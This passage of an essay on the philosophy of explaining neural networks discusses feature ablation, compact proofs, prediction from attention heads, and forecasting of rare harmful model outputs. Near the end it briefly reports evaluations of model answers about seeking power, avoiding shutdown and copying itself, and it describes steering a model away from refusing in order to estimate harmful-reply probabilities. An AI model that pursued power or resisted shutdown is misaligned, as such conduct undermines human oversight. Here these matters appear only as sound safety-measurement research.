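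Two training runs on the same texts can also produce dictionaries with different sets of directions, because training usually starts from random numbers. Paulo and Belrose studied this problem in 2025. The difference does not by itself show that either set is wrong, just as a map of a city by postcode and a map by parish may both be accurate. But a direction's appearance in one dictionary is not enough evidence that it is *the* cause of a behaviour. Lee and colleagues note that several features can seem to influence the same behaviour, and that researchers have no principled way to decide which, if any, is the real mechanism.

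The effects of intervening on a feature vary as well. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. Lee and colleagues report that this works on some inputs and fails or has unwanted effects on others, even similar ones. If the spring likewise stretched by 20 centimetres for one bag and 5 for another of the same mass, we would suspect that the equation left out something important about the bags.

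Some findings are better supported. Lee and colleagues cite research models that grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays. These models first estimate properties chosen by medical experts, such as whether the gap between the bones has narrowed, and then compute a grade from the estimates. When experts corrected the estimates, the grades improved. This directly tests what would have happened if an estimate had been different. But the experts chose their list of properties for one task, and such lists do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other datasets.

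Lee and colleagues find some evidence that autoencoders trained on different language models discover some of the same concepts, organised in similar ways. They say that, at a finer level, the concepts depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Researchers may be able to use this broad resemblance to decide where to look in a new model, but they would still have to repeat the interventions there. An explanation of one model's output does not require the same feature to exist in any other model, just as the equation for one spring does not have to fit another.

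An explanation that relies on an experimental finding does require the input to be within the range where the finding holds. Suppose an engineer has ablated a refusal feature in a thousand ordinary chats, and each time the model stopped refusing. When the model refuses another request of the same kind, she has good reason to say that the feature produced the refusal. If it refuses to continue a passage from a web page, the feature may still be the cause, but the thousand chats are much weaker evidence for that. She doesn't need to know exactly where the finding stops holding, just as someone hanging a one-kilogram bag from a spring doesn't need to know exactly what load would deform it. But she does need a reason to think that this case is within the range, and as Lange's argument implies, she must be able to give that reason before she knows whether the ablation worked. Otherwise she could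 attribute every failure to an unusual input, and no result could count against the claim that the feature causes refusals.

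## Does computing a network's output explain it?

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate the exact score the network will give each possible output for any input. The calculation is like deriving where Mars will be in 100 days, and it may count as an explanation under a literal reading of the DN model. But an engineer could check every line of it and still have no idea why the network favours one output over another.

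A very small network shows the problem. It takes one number, x, and passes it to two neurons, units that multiply their input by a weight and replace any negative result with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2x)

h₂ = max(0, −5x)

y = 0.5h₁ + 0.2h₂

If x is −3, the first neuron gives 0, the second gives 15, and the output y is 0.2 × 15 = 3. Someone could do this arithmetic without noticing that the network always outputs the absolute value of x, which is x without any minus sign. The first neuron lets positive numbers through, the second reverses the sign of negative ones, and the last two weights undo the multiplication by 2 and 5. This is easy to spot in a network with four weights, but harder in a large language model with billions.

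### Explanations that nobody can understand

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that calculating a network's output explains it. They argue that networks are explainable on four standard accounts of explanation: Hempel's two models, Salmon's later view that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it, and the mechanists' view. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. To explain one rating on Hempel's DN model, they would list all the weights, the connections between the neurons, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category, then deduce the rating from these.

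Erasmus and colleagues argue that making an explanation more complex does not stop it from being an explanation, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. If someone replaces one law in a sound deduction with a hundred laws that jointly imply it, the deduction gets longer but stays valid, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. They therefore reject the objection that such a list is far too complicated to explain anything. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but understanding depends partly on the person. They conclude that people who demand "explainable" networks already have explanations and want ones they can understand.

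They therefore define interpretation as turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. One way is to explain fewer cases. For negative inputs, we can replace the small network's equations with "it reverses the sign". Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler model, such as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. But accurate trees for useful networks tend to be very large, so this method often replaces one unreadable explanation with another.

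The distinction between explaining and understanding is useful, but the indefeasibility thesis shows only that an explanation is still an explanation when it is made longer. It doesn't show that the list of weights was an explanation in the first place. Erasmus and colleagues rely on the four accounts for that claim, and they accept what the DN model implies about irrelevant premises. They say that adding the hex to an explanation of why salt dissolves makes it much worse but leaves it an explanation. Anyone who thinks that the derivation from hexed salt explains nothing needs a better reason to accept the derivation from the weights as an explanation.

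### Are the weights a law?

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that the derivation meets even Hempel's conditions. ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI".) Hempel required laws to be general, and ruled out any statement that merely joins a finite number of particular facts. A description of a trained network is a statement of this kind, since it lists facts such as that one weight is 2 and another is −5.

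This is a good objection to treating the weights as laws, as Erasmus and colleagues do. But they could list the weights among the particular facts instead, as we listed the distance and speed of Mars. The laws would then be those that make computer hardware reliable. The derivation depends on these laws, since arithmetic implies that 0.2 × 15 is 3 but not that a machine will print "3". Engineers leave them unstated, as cooks don't mention that butter melts when heated.

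Páez also argues that nobody can check whether the listed weights are the true ones, because the inner layers are inaccessible and many different sets of weights would perform equally well. This is a serious difficulty for someone who must infer the weights from the outputs alone, but not for someone who has the file that contains them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will, and find it strange that people can know a network this completely and still not understand it.

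Páez objects to the two causal accounts, arguing that a network is a mathematical object and so talk of causes inside it is only an analogy. But a running network is also a physical process, and researchers change its output by ablating its parts, which is enough for those parts to count as causes on Woodward's account. Páez thinks an account like Woodward's would suit networks better than the four that Erasmus and colleagues chose, though he sees problems with it too.

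He proposes asking for understanding of networks instead of explanations, and he measures understanding by what people can do with their knowledge. One sign of understanding is being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different. An engineer with the weights can do this by changing the input and repeating the calculation, but she learns about only one case at a time. Erasmus and colleagues quote a stricter test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who thinks a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". Someone who has seen that the small network removes minus signs can pass this test, but memorising its four weights isn't enough.

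### A calculation that leaves nothing out

Millière and Buckner reach a similar conclusion about language models. They say a complete mathematical description of one would be a "giant composite function", an enormously long sequence of transformations, and would be useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They warn against the "Re-description Fallacy", the mistake of trying to settle questions about a model's causal mechanisms by pointing out that it only multiplies matrices or predicts the next token.

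"It predicts the next token" is a redescription, since it is equally true whether the model outputs "Sydney" or "Canberra". The full calculation is better because it runs from cause to effect, unlike the derivation of a flagpole's height from its shadow, and gives the right answer about any change to the input or the weights. But it also includes details that make no difference to the output, like an irrelevant premise about a hex. When x is −3, the first neuron of the small network outputs zero, so the network's output would still be 3 if that neuron's weights were 20 and 50 instead of 2 and 0.5.

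We could remove every weight that makes no difference to the output. But in a large model, a vast number of weights might each make a tiny difference, and a list of them all would still be an unsatisfying explanation. Irrelevant weights therefore cannot be the only reason the calculation is unsatisfying.

### Many facts from a few patterns

Kitcher's theory of explanation suggests what else might be missing. Prasetya's *ANNs and Unifying Explanations* (an ANN is an artificial neural network) uses it to reply to Erasmus and colleagues. Kitcher held that science explains by showing us how to derive many facts from the same few patterns of argument. A pattern consists of sentences with blanks, instructions for filling the blanks, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from them. In genetics, one such sentence is "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", where "homozygous"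 means having inherited the same version of a gene from both parents. The instructions say to replace A with the name of a version of a gene, such as the white one in peas.

On this theory, a set of patterns explains better if it yields conclusions about more kinds of phenomena, if it contains fewer patterns, and if its instructions restrict more tightly what can go in the blanks. Without this last quality, which Kitcher called stringency, we could derive everything from the single pattern "If A then B; A; therefore B" by putting whatever we liked in the blanks. Newton's mechanics does well on all three counts, because its few laws yield the motions of planets, cannonballs and tides, and only quantities such as masses, positions and velocities can fill the blanks.

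If Kitcher is right, explanation comes in degrees and complexity can reduce it, so the indefeasibility thesis is false. Prasetya argues that the mammogram network does badly by this standard because its conclusions concern only images of breast tissue, and deriving them takes an enormous number of premises, including one for the weight of each connection.

We could count the premises differently, by treating the weights as values that fill blanks in a pattern, as the mass of Mars does in Newton's. A single pattern (multiply, add, replace negative numbers with zero, pass the results on) would then yield the outputs of a huge variety of networks. This looks like unification, though the pattern alone barely constrains what the outputs are. As Erasmus and colleagues mention, neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, so with other weights the same pattern would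 give the opposite rating for the same mammogram. It needs millions of weights to yield one rating, whereas Newton's laws yield the orbit of Mars from only a few measurements.

Prasetya allows that the verdict would change if we could derive all the weights from a smaller set of principles. For the small network, the description "it removes the minus sign" comes close to this. It gives the right output for every possible input, and we can use it without knowing the weights.

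### Explanations as compressions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express a similar idea in terms of compression. Someone who records the position of an ideal pendulum every second for a day will have 86,400 numbers. Because the motion is regular, the equation of motion and a few starting values are enough to reproduce them. A list of random numbers usually has no description much shorter than itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network can handle new inputs well only if it has picked up regularities from its training data, and that a good explanation exposes the structure these regularities have left in the network.

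They add that compression is not enough, because a zip file need not be any more enlightening than the document it compresses. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for example, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. A table of one network's outputs for every possible input would have 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, entries. The network has only about 8,300 weights, so the weights are already a 2,000-fold compression of the table. The sentence "It outputs the largest number" is far shorter and is true of 99.92 per cent of inputs, on average across the networks, but it describes what a network does without explaining how.

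Gross and colleagues also found out how the network picks the largest of the four numbers. It divides what researchers call attention among them, and a number's share grows about 3.4 times for each increase of one in its value. If the input is 5, 12, 38 and 40, then 40 gets about 92 per cent of the attention. Another part of the network then raises each number's score according to its share, so 40 gets the highest score. The order of the four numbers hardly matters. When the researchers ablated the part that makes attention depend on position, the average accuracy stayed at about 99.9 per cent.

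This account is longer than "It outputs the largest number", but it explains more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would say it has more explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the steps in the explanation match the steps inside the network. They use "behavioural faithfulness" for a description that only gives the same outputs as the network.

However, an accuracy of 99.92 per cent leaves about 13,000 inputs that an average network gets wrong. The short account doesn't explain why the network fails on those inputs in particular, whereas the full calculation yields every output, right or wrong. Whether this omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. In a longer version of their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the maxim that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

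### What a short proof requires

Gross and colleagues trained these networks to study how understanding a network relates to proving things about it. They wanted to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. One way is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no insight, but the calculation is very long. A shorter proof has to skip most of the inputs and justify skipping them.

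We could prove that the small network from earlier gives the right absolute value for every whole number from −1,000 to 1,000 by running it 2,001 times. Or we could observe that for positive inputs the second neuron gives zero and 0.5 × 2 = 1, while for negative inputs the first neuron gives zero and 0.2 × 5 = 1. The second proof takes two lines, covers every number and shows why the network works, but writing it requires knowing what each neuron contributes.

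No account of a real network's mechanism covers everything in the network. A short proof has to assume that each part left out takes whatever values would reduce accuracy the most, so it guarantees only the accuracy that would remain. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. The table gives three of the strategies, with average guarantees and rough estimates of the arithmetic involved.

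| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assume the worst about their order | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the discovery that order hardly matters. Proofs as short as the third are easy to write but usually worthless. One strategy of about that length guaranteed an accuracy of only three in a million. Using more of the mechanism raised the guarantee to 70 per cent. Across the strategies, shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it gave better guarantees.

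Every network contains small irregularities that look like noise. A proof that cannot show how they combine must assume that they combine as harmfully as possible, and that worst case can be large even if their real effect is tiny. Gross and colleagues regard this as a main obstacle to short proofs. The 70 per cent therefore does not mean that the account of the mechanism is 30 per cent wrong.

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend such proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers arrived at it. A researcher turns the explanation into a program that takes the weights and returns a guaranteed level of performance. The explanation is accurate if this guarantee is close to the true performance, and simple if the calculation is short. Usefully, the grade doesn't depend on whether anyone feels they understand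 the network. The method also shows why running the network on every input seems to explain so little. Doing so gives a perfect guarantee but requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

So far the method has worked only on very small networks, and researchers have had to devise the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to construct them automatically. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it finds one set of features for several layers. The proof considers only the strongest feature for each neuron and counts the influence of all the others as error. In a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total on average. The researchers raised this to 80 per cent by penalising the other features during the crosscoder's training, but this also increased the crosscoder's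 error in rebuilding the activations by 20 per cent. Even then, the errors were too large for the proof to guarantee anything about the model as a whole, and the paper concludes that the method is not yet practical for large models.

### Why this output, and why this network?

"Why did the network do that?" can be a question about one output or about the network's training. The weights help explain why −3 gave 3, but not why the network has weights that remove minus signs. If an engineer trained it on pairs such as −3 and 3, or 8 and 8, those pairs would explain why it computes absolute values instead of, say, doubling its input. They would not explain why two of its weights are 2 and 0.5, since 4 and 0.25 would have worked just as well. Those values probably depend on the random numbers from which training started.

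The 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained provide some evidence about the second question. Each started from different random numbers, but all came to use much the same mechanism, so chance at the start of training can't be the main reason any one of them uses it. The task and the design of the network are much more likely explanations.

Erasmus and colleagues in effect answer both questions about the mammogram network, using a different model of explanation for each. They explain a single rating by the weights and the image. To explain why the ratings are usually accurate, they use Hempel's inductive-statistical (IS) model, treating details of the training procedure as the statistical laws. Páez objects that they don't show how such details could be laws, and that a network's reliability doesn't explain how it reached any particular rating.

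He is right about a patient who asks why the network rated her mammogram as dense, because she learns nothing from being told that it agrees with experts 90 per cent of the time. But a hospital might ask why the network works well for patients who have had breast surgery. Part of the answer may be that its developers did not exclude such patients from the training data, as Prasetya mentions. That is a reasonable answer even if nobody can state a law connecting training data with accuracy.

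The engineer answered both questions when she attributed "Sydney" to its frequency in the training texts and to the pattern of activity that training had produced. The two parts of her answer also suggest different repairs. If she ablated the pattern, this model might output "Canberra" instead, but a new model trained on the same texts would probably make the same mistake.

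## Can a model's behaviour be predicted without being explained?

The engineer who consulted the log could predict that the program would usually output "Sydney" without knowing why. But a log is little help with a new kind of input, because it contains no past outputs for inputs of that kind. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found that even then a good prediction doesn't always require an account of how the model works. They used patterns inside small networks to predict how the networks would treat unfamiliar inputs, and some patterns of this kind turned out to work against the behaviour they were correlated with.

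### Two rules that agree on the training data

Li and colleagues trained networks to sort strings of brackets into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Two different rules would do the job. The equal-count rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Take the string `())(`:

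| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing brackets so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The running total ends at zero, so the equal-count rule accepts the string. But the total falls to −1 at the third bracket, so the nesting rule rejects it.

Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `()))`, so a network could classify them all correctly by following either rule. To find out which rule each network followed, Li and colleagues tested the networks on 1,000 out-of-distribution strings that satisfied only the equal-count rule.

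The 270 networks were small transformers with one to three layers and about 50,000 to 150,000 weights. They also differed in their random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and the strength of weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. All of them classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly, but they disagreed widely about the new ones. Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, as the equal-count rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 per cent of them, including three that rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 seemed to accept a new string if and only if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it gets half of the unacceptable ones wrong. So even a very long record of a network's answers to familiar strings would not have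 shown how it would treat the new ones.

### Predicting the rule from attention

An attention head is a part of a transformer layer that gives each earlier position in the text a weight and passes on information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the network gives its answer. In some heads, violations (positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones) either all had more weight than every other position or all had less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if this was true for at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

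Almost all of these heads were of two types. A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations, such as the third bracket in `())(`. A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations only if the string has more closing brackets than opening ones, as `()))` does. Otherwise it gives more weight to the other positions, which in `())(` are the first, second and fourth brackets. Of the networks with hierarchical heads, 81 per cent had only sign-matching heads, 9 per cent had only violation-detecting heads, and 8 per cent had both.

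Networks with a hierarchical head of either type on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with such a head rejected most of the new strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected most of the new strings had no hierarchical head, so checking for one would have missed them.

Li and colleagues also tried predicting the rule from the training settings alone: the number of layers, the number of heads per layer and the weight decay. They scored each predictor by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

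| Predictor | Tested on a random selection of networks | Tested on networks with new training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings were a better predictor than the heads when the researchers had seen how other networks with the same settings behaved. When the settings were new, they were almost useless, but the heads still helped. The heads also helped among networks with the same depth and weight decay, when those networks didn't all follow the same rule. Depth and weight decay therefore don't screen off the heads from the rule in the way that air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm.

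### Removing the heads

To test whether the heads helped produce the behaviour, Li and colleagues ablated them by making every head in a network spread its weight evenly over the string. Networks with violation-detecting heads then accepted more of the badly nested strings, which suggests that these heads had helped them follow the nesting rule. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of these strings, so their sign-matching heads had apparently been suppressing the rule, even though networks with such heads were more likely to follow it.

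Changing every head at once is a crude test, because it also removes whatever else the heads do. But when the researchers ablated one head at a time, they found weaker effects in the same directions. Replacing each head's weights with their average over many strings gave similar results.

To show that sign-matching heads suppress the rule, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones. When the researchers instead classified the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. So the heads used to make the advance predictions did not, on the whole, suppress the rule. Some heads do go with the rule while working against it, but researchers can identify them only by using the new strings.

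Ablation reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average. Across the networks, the effect on familiar strings was weakly correlated with the effect on new ones (0.24), perhaps partly because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed in any network. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits, which make up for a missing part on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an engineer who tests ablations only on familiar data could miss heads that matter on new data.

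### Turning statements into questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied 79 larger transformers, each with about 19 million weights, that turn English statements into yes-or-no questions. Again, two rules fitted the training data. One moves the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does") to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" But given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

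All 79 networks handled every familiar sentence correctly. In 59 of them, at least one head in the first three layers gave the main clause's auxiliary more than a fifth of its weight in at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. About 76 per cent of these 59 networks favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. That is only about nine percentage points above the rate for all 79 networks, which the reported figures imply was about 67 per cent (53 networks). Of the 20 networks without such a head, about eight favoured the rule. The head therefore helps predict which rule a network will favour, but much less reliably than the heads in the bracket networks.

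Ablating these heads changed the networks' preference for the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, and every network still handled all the familiar sentences correctly. The heads helped predict the behaviour but seem to have played little or no part in producing it.

### How far the heads resemble a barometer

The heads in the question-forming networks closely resemble the barometer. A sign-matching head resembles it less, because removing the head does change what the network does. It is more like aspirin in the blood. People with aspirin in their blood are more likely than others to have a headache, but removing the aspirin would make the headache worse.

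We also know why barometers work, but nobody has found the equivalent of air pressure in these networks. Li and colleagues conjecture that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from an early stage of training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers, yet the heads were more common in networks trained with it.

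On Woodward's account, a sign-matching head is a cause of the network's behaviour because intervening on it changes that behaviour. But citing the head would be an odd way to explain why a network rejects `())(`, since the network rejects the string in spite of the head, as some patients recover in spite of a resistant strain of bacteria. An explanation would have to identify what makes the network reject the string, and the ablations of these heads don't.

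### Prediction as a goal in its own right

Li and colleagues argue that predicting how a model will treat new inputs is worthwhile even if the patterns used to make the prediction do not cause the behaviour. They call this goal instrumentalist, after the view that science aims to predict what we can observe rather than discover the hidden reality behind it. The practical argument is that engineers know the conditions in which a well-understood instrument may fail, and predictions from a model's internal patterns could provide similar warnings for AI.

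They also point out that causal experiments can mislead. In genetics, editing a gene can set off a response that suppresses tumours. Researchers may then unknowingly select cells in which this response is defective, which distorts their results about cancer. Geneticists have also learned useful things from correlations, such as the link between red hair and how people respond to painkillers.

This is a good case for prediction if the task is to choose between existing networks, but a weaker one if the task is to change a network. Someone who needs a bracket network that follows the nesting rule would do well to pick one with a hierarchical head. But an engineer who added more sign-matching heads because nesting networks often have them would probably make the network follow the rule less well. Li and colleagues also call the patterns traces of the algorithm that a network uses, which is a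 claim about what happens inside the network that a strict instrumentalist would not need to make.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they chose favourable conditions. Their tasks were artificial, they knew in advance which rules to look for, and they had hundreds of networks to compare. A company with one large model could not make that comparison. Individual heads may also matter less in large models, and recognisable patterns are harder to find when nobody knows the possible rules. Li and colleagues also cite work in which features with a causal role predicted errors better than features without one, so they do not claim that causes are useless for prediction.

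### Forecasting the worst query

Some forecasts use no internal patterns. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then release it to users who send billions, so harmful outputs that never appeared in testing may appear later. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, devised a way to forecast such outputs from a test in which none occurred.

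A language model samples its output, so a query that once produced a refusal might produce something harmful on another attempt. The probability that a query produces a given behaviour is called its elicitation probability. Even small elicitation probabilities matter when there are many queries. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63 per cent.

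The method has five steps:

1. Draw a test set from the same source as the queries that users will send, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S of all possible queries that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, this is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth highest.
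4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

If the line stays straight, it follows that

−ln pₙ = C n⁻ᵏ

where pₙ is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, and C and k are positive numbers that depend on the line. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0003, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.018. Then −ln p is about 8 at the first point and 4 at the second, so it halves each time n grows tenfold. It should therefore be about 2 for one query in 10,000 and 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.14 and 0.37. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the harmful output more than a third of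 the time, although the worst query in the test produced it less than one time in 50.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three distributions, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line here. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy, rather than a derivation, for why elicitation probabilities should follow the Gumbel distribution. A language model's errors shrink in a regular way as developers train it for longer, and trying more queries is a little like training for longer because both search for something better. Their confidence in the line rests mainly on how well it fits the data, much as gunners knew from experience that a cannon fires furthest at 45 degrees.

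### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries, used between 100 and 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast what would happen with up to 90,000 others. For comparison, they made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

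| What they forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad ones must have raised the average. The line also underestimated the highest probability less often than the bell curve did, 34 per cent of the time against 72 per cent, so it was less likely to give false reassurance.

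The researchers also asked a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They varied its system prompt, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular use, and forecast the highest probability of the undesirable answer that any prompt would produce. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But they warn that such answers may not reflect what a model would do in more open-ended situations.

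All these tests relied on the assumption that prompts after release come from the same source as those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that even then, the forecast can be far too low if the test misses a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts from users will contain about a hundred. With real prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven models tested.

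Instead of changing the forecast, they fine-tuned the models (trained them further) so that the highest scores in a large set of inputs lay closer to the line through the highest scores in a small one. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst prompts less dangerous. The forecast improved without anyone having to find out why any prompt led the model to reveal the password.

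### Estimating very small probabilities

The forecasts need elicitation probabilities, and counting outputs is a slow way to measure small ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the related problem of estimating how likely a random input is to produce a rare output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and looked at tokens that the network ranked first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each network on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources, such as random English words. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, too few to find even one example by counting in most cases.

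One approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different source, where those that lead to the rare output are more common, and then corrects for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as common in the new source as in the original counts for a thousandth as much. The other approach used activations. In one version, the researchers recorded the activations just before the output, split each into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 real activations into a million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, but only the activation method can estimate the probability of an output when nobody has found an input that produces it.

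Several groups have since developed other methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, also work with activations but approach the rare output in stages. For instance, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. On the same kind of networks, they found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give overestimates. Their own estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token. They contrast this work with research that looks for causes in the activations, since they measure how probable a region of activations is, not what leads the network there.

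Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to a single query with many possible replies. They steer a model away from refusing and then sample replies from this unsafe version. Each harmful reply counts in proportion to

(probability in the original model) / (probability in the unsafe version)

Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the unsafe version. It will make up about a fifth of the sample, but each occurrence is weighted by 0.0005, the ratio of the two probabilities. The average contribution is 0.2 × 0.0005 = 0.0001, which is the reply's probability in the original model. The method needed between a tenth and a twentieth as many samples as simple counting.

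Steering works because the direction added to the activations affects whether the model refuses. But the estimate doesn't assume that the same direction is responsible when the original model produces a harmful reply. Given enough samples, the weighted average would approach the right answer with any substitute model that can produce every reply the original can. Knowing something about causes makes the calculation faster, but isn't part of the result. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, repeatedly shifting effort towards the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end in the rare event.

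Researchers can even estimate such probabilities without access to a model's weights or activations. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, did this for two commercial models by sending them prompts and reading the replies. They used a small open model to turn random numbers into prompts, and estimated that replies would run to 20,000 tokens or more about 1.3 per cent of the time for GPT-5.4 and 0.03 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, each at a high reasoning setting. These figures don't measure how often users will see such replies, since few users write random prompts. In tests on other models, generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by a factor of up to about 100.

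### How often and why

A company could justifiably use Jones and colleagues' method to decide whether to release a model, even if it couldn't explain any of the harmful outputs it expects. The forecast depends only on ten probabilities and the number of queries. Suppose the ten riskiest queries in one test all ask the model to play a character, and those in another are all in a language that rarely appeared in its training data. If the ten probabilities are the same in both tests, the forecasts will be too, although the harmful outputs probably have different causes and need different remedies.

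These forecasts would not explain individual harmful outputs on Hempel's inductive-statistical model, which requires an explanation to make its outcome highly probable. A one-in-a-million chance that a query produces a harmful output is far too low, even if it makes at least one harmful output nearly certain among ten million queries. On Salmon's model, a query's elicitation probability could be part of an explanation, but only together with the factors that affect it, and the forecasts don't identify any.

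The estimates can still help identify those factors. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a query, even when the rewording wasn't meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several powers of ten. Suppose the probability is 0.01 for one wording and 0.0001 for another with the same meaning. The wording then passes Woodward's test for a cause, because changing it changes the probability. If the first version produces a harmful reply, its wording is part of the reason, although neither probability alone would have shown this.

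## Can a model's output be explained after the fact if no one could have predicted it?

Suppose a language model has only three possible output tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and −1. At a temperature of 1, the third token has a probability of about 0.2 per cent. Now suppose one component of the network, such as a feature, adds 2 to the third logit.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
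| Logits without the component | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Probabilities without it | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Logits with the component | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Probabilities with it | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

If the program draws the third token, nobody should have predicted it, since the odds were about 62 to one against. But in 10,000 runs, the token would come up about 159 times with the component and 22 times without it. The component therefore makes the token about seven times as likely and accounts for roughly 86 per cent of its appearances. Untreated syphilis similarly makes paresis more likely, although paresis remains improbable.

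The component explains why the probability was 1.6 per cent instead of 0.2. It does not explain why this run drew the third token when most runs on the same question draw the first, because the component is just as active in those runs and only the draw differs.

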